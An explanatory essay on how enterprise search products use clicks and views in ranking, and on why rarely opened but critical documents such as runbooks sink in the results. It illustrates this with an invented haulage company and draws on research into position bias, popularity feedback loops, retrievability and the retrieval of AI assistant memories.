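# Usage-based ranking and the neglect of rarely consulted critical documents

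## Usage signals and how enterprise search uses them

Enterprise search software lets an organisation's staff search its internal documents, such as wiki pages, policies, spreadsheets, tickets and chat messages. Many products use usage-based ranking, which orders results partly by usage signals such as how often people view, click or share a document and how recently someone opened it. This tends to help with everyday searches, because the page that most people opened last week is often the page the next person wants. It can work poorly for documents that people rarely open but badly need when they do. For example, nobody at a company may open the instructions for restoring a failed database for three years, and then staff may need them within minutes. By then, low traffic may have pushed the instructions far down the results. Many clean-up tools use the same counts, so the instructions may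 also be on a list of pages to archive.

Documents sit in a repository, such as a wiki or a shared drive. Search software builds an index of the repository that records each document's words, along with facts such as its author and date. When someone types a query, a ranker scores each matching document and sorts the documents by score. Google's *About retrieval and ranking*, a guide to the Agent Search service that companies use to build search over their own material, describes this work in two steps. Retrieval picks out documents "in the order of thousands"; ranking then rescores and reorders them, and the service returns the top 400. A document can therefore be in the repository and match the query but still not be returned to the person searching.

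### Four documents at an invented company

Norbury Freight is an invented haulage company with 800 employees and 40,000 documents. Four of those documents serve as examples throughout, and their figures are also invented.

| Document | What it holds | Views last year | Last edit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Holiday calendar | Bank holidays, office closures, and who covers for each team | 9,000 | Last month |
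| Database restore runbook | Steps for rebuilding the orders database from a backup | 4 | 3 years ago |
| Data-breach notification procedure | Whom the company must tell after a breach, how fast, and who signs | 6 | 2 years ago |
| Design record | Why the old billing system works the way it does | 0 | 7 years ago |

A runbook is a set of written steps for operating or restoring a system, especially during a failure. The calendar gets 900 times as many views as the other three together, but few people at Norbury would say it is that much more valuable.

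### What goes into a score

The oldest ingredient is text relevance: how well the words of a document match the words of the query. The usual formula is BM25. As Microsoft's *Improve the relevance of results by adding scoring profiles* explains, the score depends on how often the search terms appear in a document, on the document's size and on the rarity of each term. For a single term it comes to roughly this:

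term score = ln(N / n) × tf / (k + tf)

N is the number of documents in the index, and n is the number that contain the term. The count tf is how often the term appears in this document, adjusted for the document's length and for where the term appears (a title counts for more than a body). The constant k limits how much repetition can raise the score. In a worked example from Microsoft's *Customizing ranking models to improve relevance in SharePoint*, 8 of 10,035 documents contain the word "integration", which makes the first factor 7.13. With an adjusted count of 0.50 and k set to 1, the document scores 2.38. A word found in half of all documents would have a first factor of only 0.69. None of these quantities depends on readership, so Norbury's runbook would get the same text score if nobody had ever opened it.

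Freshness is how recently someone created or changed a document. Links are the second-hand evidence that other pages supply: how many of them point to a document, what wording they use, and how many steps separate it from an important page such as the intranet's front page. Then come the usage signals. A simple ranker adds all four:

score = w<sub>T</sub>T + w<sub>F</sub>F + w<sub>L</sub>L + w<sub>U</sub>U

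T, F, L and U are the document's scores for text relevance, freshness, links and usage, each from 0 to 1. Each w is the weight that the search team or a learning algorithm has given to the corresponding score.

Suppose the orders database fails on a bank holiday, and the engineer on call types "database restore bank holiday". The runbook matches the first two words very well. The calendar matches the last two and also mentions the database team, because it lists who covers for them.

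| Ingredient | Weight | Restore runbook | Holiday calendar |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Text relevance | 0.6 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Freshness | 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| Links | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Usage | 0.2 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Score | | 0.51 | 0.63 |

The calendar ranks above the runbook, but without the usage term the runbook would have scored higher, 0.51 to 0.43. With the other weights unchanged, the calendar moves ahead once the usage weight exceeds 0.08, so usage can decide which of two documents ranks first without dominating the formula.

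The example measures usage crudely, as a share of the most-viewed document's views. Search.gov, the US government's search service for federal websites, uses a gentler, logarithmic scale. According to *Relevance Ranking*, its public account of its method, going from 10 clicks to 100 adds about as much to a page's boost as going from 100 to 1,000. On a scale of that kind, the runbook's four views would be worth about 0.18, and the runbook would still rank lower, with a score of 0.55 against 0.63. Search.gov also multiplies its factors, whereas the formula above adds them. Multiplying gives a popular page with no matching words a score of zero, but it also means that low popularity lowers the score of even a perfect text match.

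### Systems that document their use of clicks and views

Microsoft's *SharePoint 2013 Search* gives an unusually specific account of how SharePoint, the company's document repository and intranet software, used usage signals. Its 2013 ranker had four features based on clicks and views.

| Feature | What it measures | Effect on rank | Norbury's runbook |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| QueryLogClicks | Clicks on the document in search results, per query | Boost | Almost none |
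| QueryLogSkips | Clicks on a lower-placed result instead of this one, per query | Penalty | Possible, if its title is obscure |
| LastClicks | Time of the last click in search results | Boost | Faded |
| EventRate | Clicks and views outside search results | Boost | Almost none |

Unlike the other signals, the skip penalty can lower a document's rank without anyone having opened it and judged it unhelpful, because users skip results based on a title and a few words of summary. A fifth feature, ClickDistance, counts the links between a document and an authoritative page and, despite its name, does not depend on users' clicks.

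According to Microsoft's *Overview of analytics processing in SharePoint Server*, the software keeps one count of all events and another of recent ones, by default those from the last 14 days. Norbury's breach procedure gets six views a year. Even if those views were spread as far apart as possible, its recent count would be zero on at least 281 days out of 365. Microsoft also notes that older items tend to have higher all-time counts because they have had longer to collect activity. To correct for this, activity ranking looks for trends and lifts newer documents that are getting a lot of use. This is sensible when a busy new page competes with a busy old one, but an old page with no traffic gains nothing from either all-time counts or activity ranking.

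Usage can also affect scores that seem to measure only text relevance. The example BM25 definition in Microsoft's guide to ranking models covers the title, the body and a field called QLogClickedText, which, judging by its name, stores the text of queries that led people to click on the document. If so, a frequently clicked page gradually accumulates the words its readers search with, while the runbook has only the words its author chose.

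Google later added popularity as a ranking signal in Cloud Search, its product for searching a company's Google Workspace files and other connected sources. Google's *Using document popularity in Cloud Search rankings* (2022) announced that documents many users had clicked on would get priority in the overall rankings. The feature was on by default. Google's current developer guide, *Improve search quality*, still describes a boost for items that users frequently click in recent queries. Separate boosts favour items the individual searcher has recently viewed, edited or clicked. Organisations can partly offset these boosts, for instance by giving a document their own quality value between 0 and 1. They can also switch off freshness and personalisation, but the guide describes no such switch for popularity.

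Newer products collect more kinds of activity and publish less about how they weigh it. Glean, which sells search across a firm's workplace applications, lists document access patterns, sharing frequency and references between applications among its signals of importance. It gathers activity data from Slack, Teams, plug-ins and a Chrome extension, according to Glean's *Knowledge Graph*, and customers can send in further views, edits and result clicks through Glean's *Activity API*. Some of this data shapes only the individual's own results. Data that shapes results for whole groups must cover several users to pass a privacy threshold, which a runbook opened by a single engineer might not meet. Outsiders cannot look up how heavily activity counts relative to text. Glean trains its relevance models on each company's data. Customers get no direct control over the parameters because changes could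 have "surprising, unintended, and far-reaching consequences", according to the post *Improving Glean Search results quality* on Glean's community forum.

Agent Search is more open. Google lists user events among its retrieval signals and offers a further reordering based on them when it serves results. Google's *Customize search results ranking* lists the signals that customers can use in their own ranking formula. One of them, pctr_rank, reflects a predicted click-through rate, which estimates from past user behavior how likely people are to click on a result. Customers can leave it out. The simplest sample formula has no click signal and gives a weight of 0.7 to similarity of meaning and 0.3 to keyword match.

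AI assistants such as Microsoft's Copilot can now use the same signals. Microsoft offers companies a browser extension that records when employees view or edit items in connected non-Microsoft applications. According to Microsoft's *Extension for Copilot connectors*, frequently viewed tickets, documents or pages "might appear higher in Copilot responses". Past traffic can therefore influence the answer an employee gets, even if the employee never sees a list of results.

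### Search that leaves clicks out of the score

Not every product uses clicks in ranking. On the forum of Elastic, whose software many search systems use, someone asked whether its Enterprise Search product did. The reply, in the thread *Click API and result ranking*, was that analytics show which documents people click more, but the software does not use clicks to calculate scores. This is consistent with Elastic's *Click API*, which sends click data to an analytics dashboard.

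Elastic's *Leverage your data to build better search faster* (2021) introduced a feature in the company's App Search product that used clicks to suggest which results to promote for a given query. A forum thread, *Elastic App Search Analytics*, describes automated promotions as a way to improve ranking over time. Clicks could therefore change which results appeared at the top without entering the score. Elastic also has a guide for customers who want to blend popularity with the text score themselves.

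The intranet of a British government department is a cleaner counterexample. uktrade's *How search works* lists every default boost, and nearly all of them depend on where and how the words match. A match in a title counts 4, in a heading 3, and in the body 1; an exact phrase counts 10, and words exactly as typed count 3.5. The software multiplies these, so a search for a page's exact title earns a multiplier of 140. None of the boosts uses views or clicks. An engineer who typed "database restore runbook" into that system would very probably find a page of that name at the top, even if nobody had opened it since it was written. If the engineer didn't know the title, finding the page would depend on the author having used the right words.

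### Why vendors use clicks

One reason is that clicks take little extra work to collect, because people produce them while doing their jobs. Even a modest company generates thousands a week. The alternative is to have people judge by hand which documents answer which queries. Elastic's guide suggests at least 5,000 labelled pairs of query and document before a team trains a ranking model, which is a lot of tedious work for a company like Norbury. Search.gov's click factor needs no hand labelling, and new customers are told to expect it to take 30 days to warm up.

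Clicks also carry information that the text lacks. If two pages are both titled "Expenses policy" and staff keep opening one of them, that one is probably in force. Microsoft says it aims to bring up what users themselves consider most useful, and Google expected popularity to reduce the time and effort of finding a document. Neither company supports this with measurements in those documents, but some effect is very likely. Click data goes stale, and some products allow for that. Squiz's *Using click data to improve rankings*, a guide to the Funnelback search engine, explains how administrators can limit the data to recent weeks so that it does not reflect clicks on documents that have since changed or moved.

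Enterprise search also relies on usage because company files contain few links. Web search engines could use links to rank pages because authors across the web link to pages they find worthwhile. A company's files are mostly spreadsheets, slides and PDFs in folders, and their authors seldom link to anything. SharePoint's example BM25 definition is consistent with this explanation, as it gives the clicked-query field a weight of 0.31 and link text a weight of 0.02. This evidence is weak because the fields differ in length and the weights are not strictly comparable. Another example in the same guide also gives a substantial weight to ClickDistance, which is based entirely on links.

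GOV.UK, the British government's public website, added page views to its search ranking in 2014. *How GOV.UK site search works* (2014) explained that this brought the more common needs to the top, but acknowledged that very popular content sometimes outweighed more specific results. In the developers' documentation, *search-api*, a page's popularity is 1 divided by its position in the traffic table, so the busiest page gets 1, the next 0.5 and the next 0.33. (The *search-api* page on popularity, updated in February 2026, adds an adjustable offset to the position.) Without the offset, the thousandth page gets 0.001 and the ten-thousandth 0.0001. The popularity score therefore barely separates those two pages, and it puts both far below the few most visited ones.

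Ranking by popularity is roughly right if the aim is to satisfy as many searches as possible. Thousands of people want the calendar and four want the runbook, so a ranker that favours the calendar will disappoint fewer of them. But this approach counts every failed search equally, whatever the person was trying to do. The GOV.UK developers call popularity "the main proxy for 'good'" and list this among the known problems with their search. They say that popularity reinforces itself, and that they might be able to rely less on page views if they had other signals of quality.

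## How ranking by popularity reinforces itself

The GOV.UK developers worry about a loop in which popularity reinforces itself. A document's rank determines its exposure, meaning how often the search engine shows it to users. Exposure limits how many clicks the document can collect, and the ranker then uses those clicks to rank it in later searches.

Suppose Norbury has two equally good guides to claiming expenses, A and B. Searchers look at the first position in 60% of searches and at the second in 20%, and they click on half of the results they look at. A happens to start on top, perhaps because someone uploaded it earlier. After 100 searches A has about 30 clicks and B about 10, although nobody prefers A. A ranker that sorts by clicks will keep A on top, and after 1,000 searches A will have about 300 clicks and B about 100. If B had started on top, these counts would be reversed.

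B could be much better than A and still get fewer clicks. Even if everyone who looked at B clicked on it, B would get 20 clicks per 100 searches, compared with A's 30. B can overtake A only if people who look at B are more than three times as likely to click as people who look at A.

Mixing usage with other signals limits the damage. Norbury's example weights are 0.2 for usage and 0.6 for text relevance. With these weights, even if A were the company's most-clicked document, with a usage score of 1.00 against B's 0.33, its advantage would be only 0.13 points. B could make that up with a text score 0.22 higher than A's, but a gap that large is unlikely because two guides to the same task use mostly the same words.

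### Position bias

The loop depends on position bias, the tendency to click results placed higher, whatever their relevance. Radlinski and Joachims, in *Minimally Invasive Randomization for Collecting Unbiased Preferences from Clickthrough Logs*, observed this bias in a search engine they ran for arXiv, a large archive of academic papers. Users clicked on the fifth result in only about 5% of queries, but they clicked on the fiftieth result more often than that when the engine moved it to first or second place. The fiftieth result was probably no better than the fifth, but more people saw it there.

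They also describe a 2005 study in which Joachims and colleagues asked volunteers to find specific information with Google. The researchers swapped the top two results for some volunteers, and expert judges later rated each result's relevance. When the swap put the better result second, volunteers clicked on the top result in 12 of 36 cases and on the better one in 9. Relevance still had some effect, since in the unswapped lists where the better result was on top, volunteers clicked on it in 20 of 36 cases and on the result below it in 2.

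*Topical interests and the mitigation of search engine bias* (Fortunato, Flammini and colleagues, 2006) used 7 million queries to the AltaVista search engine to estimate how steeply clicks fall with rank. The probability of a click was roughly proportional to rank<sup>−1.6</sup>. On that curve, second place gets a third as many clicks as first, as in the expenses example, and tenth place gets a fortieth. The figures for single places are partly guesswork, because the data showed which page of ten results a click came from but not which result was clicked (Fortunato, Menczer and colleagues, 2006, *The egalitarian effect of search engines*).

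### How long a new page might wait

Cho and Roy (2004), in *Impact Of Search Engines On Page Popularity*, looked for this feedback loop on the public web. They measured popularity mainly by links, because search engines then relied heavily on PageRank, which scores a page by the number and importance of the pages linking to it. They downloaded 154 websites twice, seven months apart, and counted the links to 7.8 million pages that appeared both times. The 20% of pages with the most links at the start gained more than 70% of the new links, while the bottom 60% gained almost none.

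These data can't show that search engines were responsible. People who browse by following links also tend to land on much-linked pages, and nobody could observe the same web without search engines. The top fifth of pages also gained less, relative to the links they already had, than pages between the 60th and 80th percentiles.

Cho and Roy therefore compared two mathematical models. In both, a page has a quality Q, which is the chance that a visitor will like it, and a popularity P, which is the share of all users who currently like it. Any user is equally likely to make any given visit. The models differ in how people find pages:

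- In the random-surfer model, people only follow links and never search. Visits to a page are proportional to P.
- In the search-dominant model, people find pages only through one search engine, which always returns the same pages in the same order, ranked purely by popularity. Visits are proportional to P<sup>9/4</sup>.

The exponent 9/4 comes from two measurements. Clicks were roughly proportional to rank<sup>−3/2</sup>, and a page's rank was roughly proportional to PageRank<sup>−3/2</sup>, so clicks were roughly proportional to PageRank<sup>9/4</sup>. If 90% of users like one page and 10% like another, the more popular page gets 9 times as many visits in the random-surfer model and 140 times as many in the search-dominant model.

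Growth in both models then follows one equation:

dP/dt = c × P<sup>k</sup> × (Q − P)

Here k is 1 for surfing and 9/4 for searching, and c is a constant that keeps the total number of visits the same in both models. P<sup>k</sup> stands for the visits that existing popularity brings in. Q − P is the share of users who would like the page but haven't come across it yet.

Cho and Roy worked this out for a page that every user would like on seeing it, but that only one in 100 million likes at the start. When users surfed, the page reached nearly everyone in under 25 units of time. When they searched, it took 1,650 units, or 66 times as long (rounded to 60 in the paper's introduction). The page stayed obscure for almost all of that time, then became popular almost instantly.

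The factor of 66 depends heavily on the starting point. While a page is obscure, its waiting time in the search-dominant model is proportional to its initial popularity raised to the power −5/4. The same equation gives a wait of about 93 units if ten users in 100 million liked the page at the start, and about 5 units if a hundred did, which is shorter than with surfing. One employee out of 800 is a far larger share than any of these, so the 66-fold delay should not carry over to a company like Norbury. A page that starts with low popularity may still stay unpopular there for a long time unless something brings it readers.

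### Why specific queries weaken the loop

If search engines strengthened the loop as much as the search-dominant model implies, sites that many others link to would get an enormous share of web traffic. Fortunato and colleagues checked this against data on 28,164 sites, 26,124 picked at random and 2,040 taken from among the sites with the most traffic. They got link counts from Yahoo and traffic figures from Alexa, a company whose browser toolbar recorded which sites its users visited over three months.

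Researchers assumed that a site's traffic grows as the number of links to it raised to some power. With an exponent of 1, traffic rises in proportion to links, and with a higher exponent, popular sites get more than a proportional amount of traffic.

| Case | Exponent | Traffic of a site with 100 times as many links |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Browsing only | 1 | 100 times as much |
| Simple search model | 1.8 to 2.25 | 4,000 to 32,000 times as much |
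| Observed | About 0.8 | 40 times as much |

Traffic was more evenly spread than either model predicted. The exponent of 0.8 describes only part of the observed curve, which flattens for the most-linked sites, but the search model's prediction was clearly far off.

Their explanation is that people type specific queries. In the search-dominant model, every search ranks all pages, whereas a real search returns only the pages that match the query. Suppose Norbury's search engine ranked its 40,000 documents purely by popularity and listed all of them every time. With clicks proportional to rank<sup>−1.6</sup>, the most popular document would get 23 million times as many clicks as the least popular one. If only ten documents matched a query, and these two were among them, the most popular would get 40 times as many clicks as the least popular.

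Suppose each page has a probability h of matching any given query. Fortunato and colleagues found in simulations that the 1/h most popular pages then get about equal numbers of clicks. If one page in a thousand matches, for example, popularity makes almost no difference to clicks among the top thousand. They measured how many results 200,000 real queries returned and simulated 4.5 million queries with the same distribution of result counts. After they aligned the simulated traffic curve with the data, it followed the observed traffic over a ten-thousandfold range of link counts.

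This is good evidence that specific queries matter, but it has weaknesses. Toolbar users may not have been typical of web users. The traffic figures covered whole sites, while the link counts covered only main pages. The data also mixed visits from searching with visits from browsing and bookmarks. Because the data were a snapshot, they can't show whether the gap between popular and obscure sites was growing. The paper mentions another possible explanation, that people may not bother to link to sites anyone can find by searching.

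The simulation also assumed that a page's chance of matching a query is unrelated to its popularity, which may be wrong for a company. Norbury's holiday calendar mentions every office and every team, so it matches a lot of queries. Indexing the queries behind past clicks, as SharePoint appears to do, would make frequently clicked pages match even more queries.

### Small groups of documents can gain

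Popularity ranking sometimes helps rare documents. Germano, Gómez and Le Mens (2019), in *The Few-get-richer*, argue that when items fall into two kinds, the kind with fewer items can get more of the total clicks. People who want the rarer kind have only a few items to choose from, so their clicks concentrate on those few and move them up the list. Other people, who don't mind which kind they get, then click on them because they are near the top.

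They tested this on 786 people recruited online. Each participant said whether they were a cat person, a dog person or neither, then chose one picture from a vertical list of 20 cats and dogs. The dogs started at the bottom. For some participants the order never changed, and for others the software re-sorted the list by number of clicks as people made their choices.

| Dog pictures in the list | Share of clicks on dogs, fixed order | Share of clicks on dogs, popularity order |
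| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 27% | 71% |
| 8 | 40% | 76% |
| 12 | 37% | 69% |
| 17 | 44% | 53% |

Under popularity ranking, 3 dog pictures together drew more clicks than 17 did. With a fixed order the opposite happened, as one would expect.

Some of this was probably luck. Each re-sorted list was run only once, with about 100 people, and early clicks affected what everyone afterwards saw. Dog people also outnumbered cat people by 55% to 30%, and the group that saw 8 dog pictures had unusually many dog people. When Germano and colleagues simulated the experiment with the same mix of people in every group, the share of clicks on dogs fell steadily from 75% with 3 dog pictures to 47% with 17. The simulation supports their account, but less strongly than new data would, because they had fitted it to the same experiment.

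In a company, a niche document with a regular audience may therefore rank quite well. If Norbury has two guides to customs forms and a dozen people search for one every week, those guides will collect clicks quickly and may rise above more general pages. In the simulations, the effect survived even when seven times as many people preferred the more common kind of item. But it depends on some people continuing to look for the rare items. Nobody looks for the database restore runbook in an ordinary week, so it has no regular readers whose clicks would raise its rank.

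### Which result fits a company repository

The delay that Cho and Roy calculated is compatible with the even spread that Fortunato and colleagues observed. The search-dominant model describes competition within one list of results, which Cho and Roy suggest treating as the pages returned for a single query, such as "XML". The traffic data combine the outcomes of a huge number of different queries. A document can therefore do badly in long lists and well in short ones, and how it does at a company depends largely on the queries people type.

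Searching for a rarely used document by its exact title can place it above a popular one, even when the ranker counts usage. If an engineer types "database restore runbook", the runbook might get a text score of 0.95 and the calendar 0.15. With their other scores unchanged, the runbook ranks higher, with a combined score of 0.60 compared with 0.42 for the calendar.

Another engineer types "orders system down", and 600 pages match about equally well, including project plans, old tickets and minutes of meetings about the orders team. Text relevance can't separate them, so freshness, links and usage largely determine the order. The runbook is old and rarely opened, so it will rank far down. If it ranks 60th, it would get about one click for every 700 on the top result, based on the AltaVista curve.

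The engineer who wrote the runbook knows its title and could probably find it with any of these systems. Someone on call for the first time is more likely to search for a symptom or an error message. So the people who need the runbook most probably use the queries for which its rank depends most on popularity.

Search engines that match by meaning as well as by words may make this worse, because they can return pages that share few words with the query. If Norbury's engine retrieved 2,000 of the company's 40,000 documents for every query, a number on the scale of Agent Search's first step, h would be 0.05. By the rule from the traffic simulations, popularity would then stop mattering only among the top 20 documents. This estimate is too pessimistic, because a real ranker also sorts the candidates by relevance, but it suggests that specific queries offer less protection as the list of candidates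 grows.

None of these studies measured a company's internal search. Companies have far fewer searchers than the web does, and employees often reach documents through a bookmark or a link from a colleague. Those routes can keep a document in use even when it ranks poorly, though they may not help at night, when the colleague who has the link is asleep.

### Showing unseen pages at random

One remedy is to give obscure pages some exposure that they haven't earned through clicks. Pandey, Roy and colleagues (2005), in *Shuffling a Stacked Deck*, proposed a simple way to do it:

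1. Put every matching page that no monitored user has ever visited into a pool, and shuffle the pool.
2. Rank all the other matching pages by popularity as usual.
3. Fill the results from the top down. At each place, take the next page from the pool with probability r, and otherwise take the next page from the ranked list.

They recommend setting r to 0.1, so that about one result in ten is an untested page, and perhaps leaving the top result alone. Each untested page takes a place that a page of known quality could have had, so they judged each setting by the average quality of the pages people clicked on over a long period. Their main simulation had 10,000 pages on one topic and 1,000 users who made a total of 1,000 visits a day. Adding 10% randomness gave most of the possible benefit, and limiting it to unvisited pages worked better than shuffling pages of every kind.

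The benefit was substantial when the average page got about 0.1 visits a day, and at rates up to ten times higher or lower. When the average page got 1,000 visits a day, people found the good pages without help. If each of Norbury's 800 employees opened one search result a day, its documents would average 0.02 visits a day each, which is within the range where the benefit was substantial. The comparison is rough because all the simulated pages competed in a single list.

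Pandey and colleagues also ran a live test on a website of jokes and quotations with 962 volunteers. The site always held 1,000 items, and new items replaced old ones after 30 days. Half of the volunteers, chosen at random, saw the items ranked strictly by the number of "funny" votes. The others saw the same ranking, but with all unseen items inserted in random order from rank 21 down. Over the last 15 days of the 45-day test, the share of votes that were "funny" was about 60% higher in the group that saw the inserted items.

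That is a large improvement, and it came from real users. However, the live test protected the top 20 places and then showed every unseen item in a block, which differs from the recommended mix of one in ten. The evidence for that mix comes from simulations. Jokes are also unusually easy to test this way, because any visitor can tell at once whether one is funny.

The scheme would have to change to help the documents at Norbury. The restore runbook had four views last year, so it would never enter a pool of unvisited pages. The design record had no views last year, but somebody surely opened it when it was new, which would exclude it too. A company could fill the pool with pages that nobody has opened recently.

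Even then, each page would rarely appear. Suppose 300 of the 600 pages that match "orders system down" are in the pool, ten people type that query each week, and the first page of results has one random place. The runbook would appear there about once every 30 weeks. Each search on the night the database failed would have a 1 in 300 chance of showing it there.

### Correcting clicks for position

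A company can also leave the results mostly as they are and change how it counts clicks. The simplest correction is to divide a document's clicks by the number of times people looked at it. In the expenses example, A had 30 clicks from 60 looks and B had 10 from 20, so both come to 0.5 and the false difference between them disappears.

To do this, the company has to know how often people look at each position. The correction is also unreliable far down the list. If people look at a position once in 1,000 searches, a single stray click counts as much as 1,000 clicks on a result that everyone sees. For a document at a position that nobody has looked at, the correction divides zero by zero, which is undefined.

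Radlinski and Joachims devised FairPairs, a method that doesn't need these estimates. For each search, the software groups neighbouring results into pairs, either 1–2, 3–4 and so on, or 2–3, 4–5 and so on. It swaps the two results in each pair with a probability of 50% and counts clicks only on the lower one. To compare documents A and B, the company compares how often people clicked on A when it was just below B with how often they clicked on B when it was just below A. Both documents are at the same disadvantage, so any difference should come from the documents themselves. In the expenses example, each guide would get about 10 clicks per 100 searches when it was in second place, so the company would see that they were equally good.

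No result moves by more than one place, so searchers lose very little. The paper proves that the comparisons are free of position bias under two assumptions. The first is that people choose by relevance alone and do not skip a document because they recognise it. The second is that a result's clicks depend more on its own relevance than on that of the result just above it. The first assumption may fail in a company, where staff often see the same documents repeatedly.

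The trial of FairPairs ran for about three months on the arXiv search engine and covered 44,399 queries. To get a result that was probably worse than its neighbours, the engine randomly swapped the fiftieth result with one of the top eight. When the fiftieth result was the lower one in a pair, people clicked on it less often than on a top result in the same position. The difference was statistically significant for the first five pairs of positions. The trial therefore checked that the comparisons favour the better result, but it didn't measure whether a ranker trained on them gives people better results.

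FairPairs can do little for a document already far down the list. It could move a runbook from 60th place to 59th or 61st, where hardly anyone would see it. Radlinski and Joachims note that a system could collect the missing comparisons by occasionally inserting random documents into the results, but this would bring back the drawbacks of random exposure.

Better exposure and fairer counting would both help a good document that is unpopular only because few people have seen it. The restore runbook has a different problem, because most people who see it don't need it that day and have no reason to open it. Even if Norbury removed position bias, the usage score would still rank the calendar above the runbook.

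## Why an unread document may still be needed

Norbury's design record for the old billing system had no views last year. There are three possible causes:

- It is useless. Norbury may have replaced the billing system, so nobody will ever need the explanation again.
- The search engine never showed it. People may have searched for "why are invoices rounded up", failed to find it in the results and given up.
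- The occasion for it has not come yet. Nobody changed the billing system last year, but someone may have to next year.

Archiving the record is harmless only if it is useless. Nobody can find that out from a log of views, because the log would show zero in all three cases. On average, the views that come from real needs are

views = r × p × T

Here r is the need rate, the expected number of times per year someone needs the document, p is the chance that this person finds it, and T is the number of years the log covers. A document that staff need once a year but find one time in ten gets as many views as one they need once in ten years and always find.

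It would help a little if Norbury's search engine logged every result it displayed, because the company could then check whether the design record had ever appeared on anyone's screen. But if the record had appeared 500 times without a click, the company still wouldn't know whether it was useless or the searchers had been looking for something else.

### How many documents never appear

A company can also measure exposure without waiting for users, by running a set of queries and seeing which documents come up. A document's score on this test is its retrievability. Azzopardi and Vinay (2024), in *Accessibility in Information Retrieval*, a paper first published in 2008, adapted the idea from transport planning, where planners count the jobs or shops that people can reach within a given distance. They compare a query to a bus route, with documents as the stops. The formula is

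R(d) = Σ<sub>q</sub> o<sub>q</sub> × f(rank of d for q)

The sum covers all the queries in the set, and o<sub>q</sub> is how likely people are to type query q. The function f converts a rank into a score. In the simpler version, f is 1 if the document is among the top c results and 0 otherwise. In the other version, f is 1/rank<sup>β</sup>, which decreases gradually down the list. Suppose Norbury's runbook ranks 60th for "orders system down". In the simpler version with c = 10, that query adds nothing to the runbook's score, and in the gradual version with β = 1, it adds o<sub>q</sub>/60.

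Researchers usually summarise how unequal the scores are with the Gini coefficient, which economists use for incomes. With N documents sorted from the lowest score to the highest, it is

G = Σ<sub>i</sub> (2i − N − 1) R(i) / (N × Σ<sub>i</sub> R(i))

G is 0 if every document has the same score and close to 1 if one document has the entire total score. For four documents with scores of 0, 1, 1 and 8, G is 24/40, or 0.6.

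Roy, Carevic and Mayr (2023), in *Retrievability in an Integrated Retrieval System*, applied this to GESIS Search, a German search engine for social science publications, datasets and "variables" (individual survey questions). They took the queries people typed between July 2017 and July 2022, removed repeats and ran them again with BM25.

| | Publications | Datasets | Variables |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
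| Distinct queries | 345,144 | 268,208 | 23,909 |
| In the top 10 for at least one query | 92% | 58% | 10% |
| Gini coefficient, top 10 | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| In the top 100 for at least one query | 99.8% | 99% | 50% |
| Gini coefficient, top 100 | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.48 |

Ten results for each of 23,909 queries make about 239,000 places. There were 523,000 variables, so more than half of them could not have appeared in the top ten. There were 2.7 million places for the 64,000 datasets, yet 42% of the datasets never reached the top ten. BM25 doesn't use clicks, so this inequality came entirely from how well the text matched the queries. A company that turned off its usage signals could still have many documents that nobody sees.

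The coefficient of 0.48 makes the variables look more equal than they were. A Gini coefficient can't be lower than the share of items that score zero, and half the variables never appeared in the top 100. The calculation probably left out that half. With them included, the coefficient would be about 0.74, the highest of the three.

A restore runbook should appear for only a few queries, so low retrievability is not always a fault. *Findability* (2023) proposes a measure that counts only the queries for which a document is relevant. This measure suits a runbook better, but someone first has to identify those queries.

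Retrievability scores depend heavily on the choice of queries. When Roy and colleagues compared scores from the full log with scores from distinct queries, the two lists of the 1,000 most retrievable publications had only about 190 in common. In *Measuring the retrievability of digital library content using analytics data*, Jahani, Azzopardi and Sanderson (2024) studied how easily people found a digital library's content through Google. Scores from simulated queries predicted this poorly, and much of the variation seemed to come from what people actually typed.

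Norbury would therefore do better to use real queries, but a log from a year without a database failure contains few of the queries that staff would type during one. *With Argus Eyes* (2026) suggests a partial solution for search engines that match by meaning. These engines represent each text as a list of numbers, and the paper reports that hard-to-retrieve items can be predicted from these numbers alone, before anyone types a query.

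### Judging a document that nobody has seen

If the search engine never shows a document, the company also gets no evidence about whether it would have helped. *Causal Memory Policy* (Behnam and Wang, 2026) analyses this problem for AI assistants that store notes from past conversations, called memories. For each new question, a retriever picks a few memories, and a language model reads them before answering. The store resembles a company's repository, and the retriever its search engine.

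They define a memory's utility as the improvement in answers from having it in the store, and show that it is a product:

U(m | q, c) = P(m ∈ R | q, c) × U<sub>R</sub>(m | q, c)

Here m is the memory, q is the question, c is the context (such as the type of task), and R is the set of memories the retriever returns. The first factor is the chance that the retriever returns m. The second is how much better the answer is, on average, when m is in R than when another memory takes its place.

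Their non-identifiability theorem covers the case in which the first factor is zero:

If P(m ∈ R | q, c) = 0, then U(m | q, c) = 0, whatever the value of U<sub>R</sub>(m | q, c).

If the retriever never returns a memory, deleting it doesn't change what the model reads, so the answers stay the same. An experiment that randomly adds or removes this memory while keeping the rest of the store fixed therefore can't show how useful it would be once retrieved. Repeating the experiment doesn't help, because the data would be the same whether the memory was vital or worthless.

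This is easy to miss because the calculation still gives an estimate, which is zero. In one test, Behnam and Wang asked a model which streaming service a user had started using most recently. A memory that mentioned a free trial of Disney+ ranked 23rd of 458, and the model read only six. They randomly removed memories from the store 90 times, and the model received the same six each time. The estimated utility of the Disney+ memory was exactly 0, with a standard error of 0, which looks like a precise finding that the memory is worthless. When they showed the model the memory six times, the estimate rose to 0.70, with a standard error of 0.33.

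They measured how common this is on two benchmarks in which annotators had marked the memories each question requires. On LongMemEval, the retriever never returned 61 of the 113 required memories (54%). On LoCoMo, where one conversation has many questions, it missed the required memory in 67% of 359 question-memory pairs. The LongMemEval figure comes from only 30 questions, all needing evidence from several conversations, so it may be higher than for ordinary questions.

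Returning more results would have solved the problem only by returning much of the store. In Mem0, a memory system already in use, the stores held 291 memories on average. Recovering half of the missed ones would have required returning 138 memories per question, and recovering 90% would have required 286.

### Testing memories by showing them at random

Behnam and Wang propose a remedy similar to the random mixing that Pandey and colleagues tested, but they use it to measure usefulness:

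1. Choose a pool of memories to test, about 32 in the main experiment.
2. Reserve two of the model's six places for memories from the pool, and fill the other four as usual.
3. Ask the question 90 times, rotating the pool at random so that each memory gets five or six turns.
4. Subtract the average score of the answers without a memory from the average score with it.

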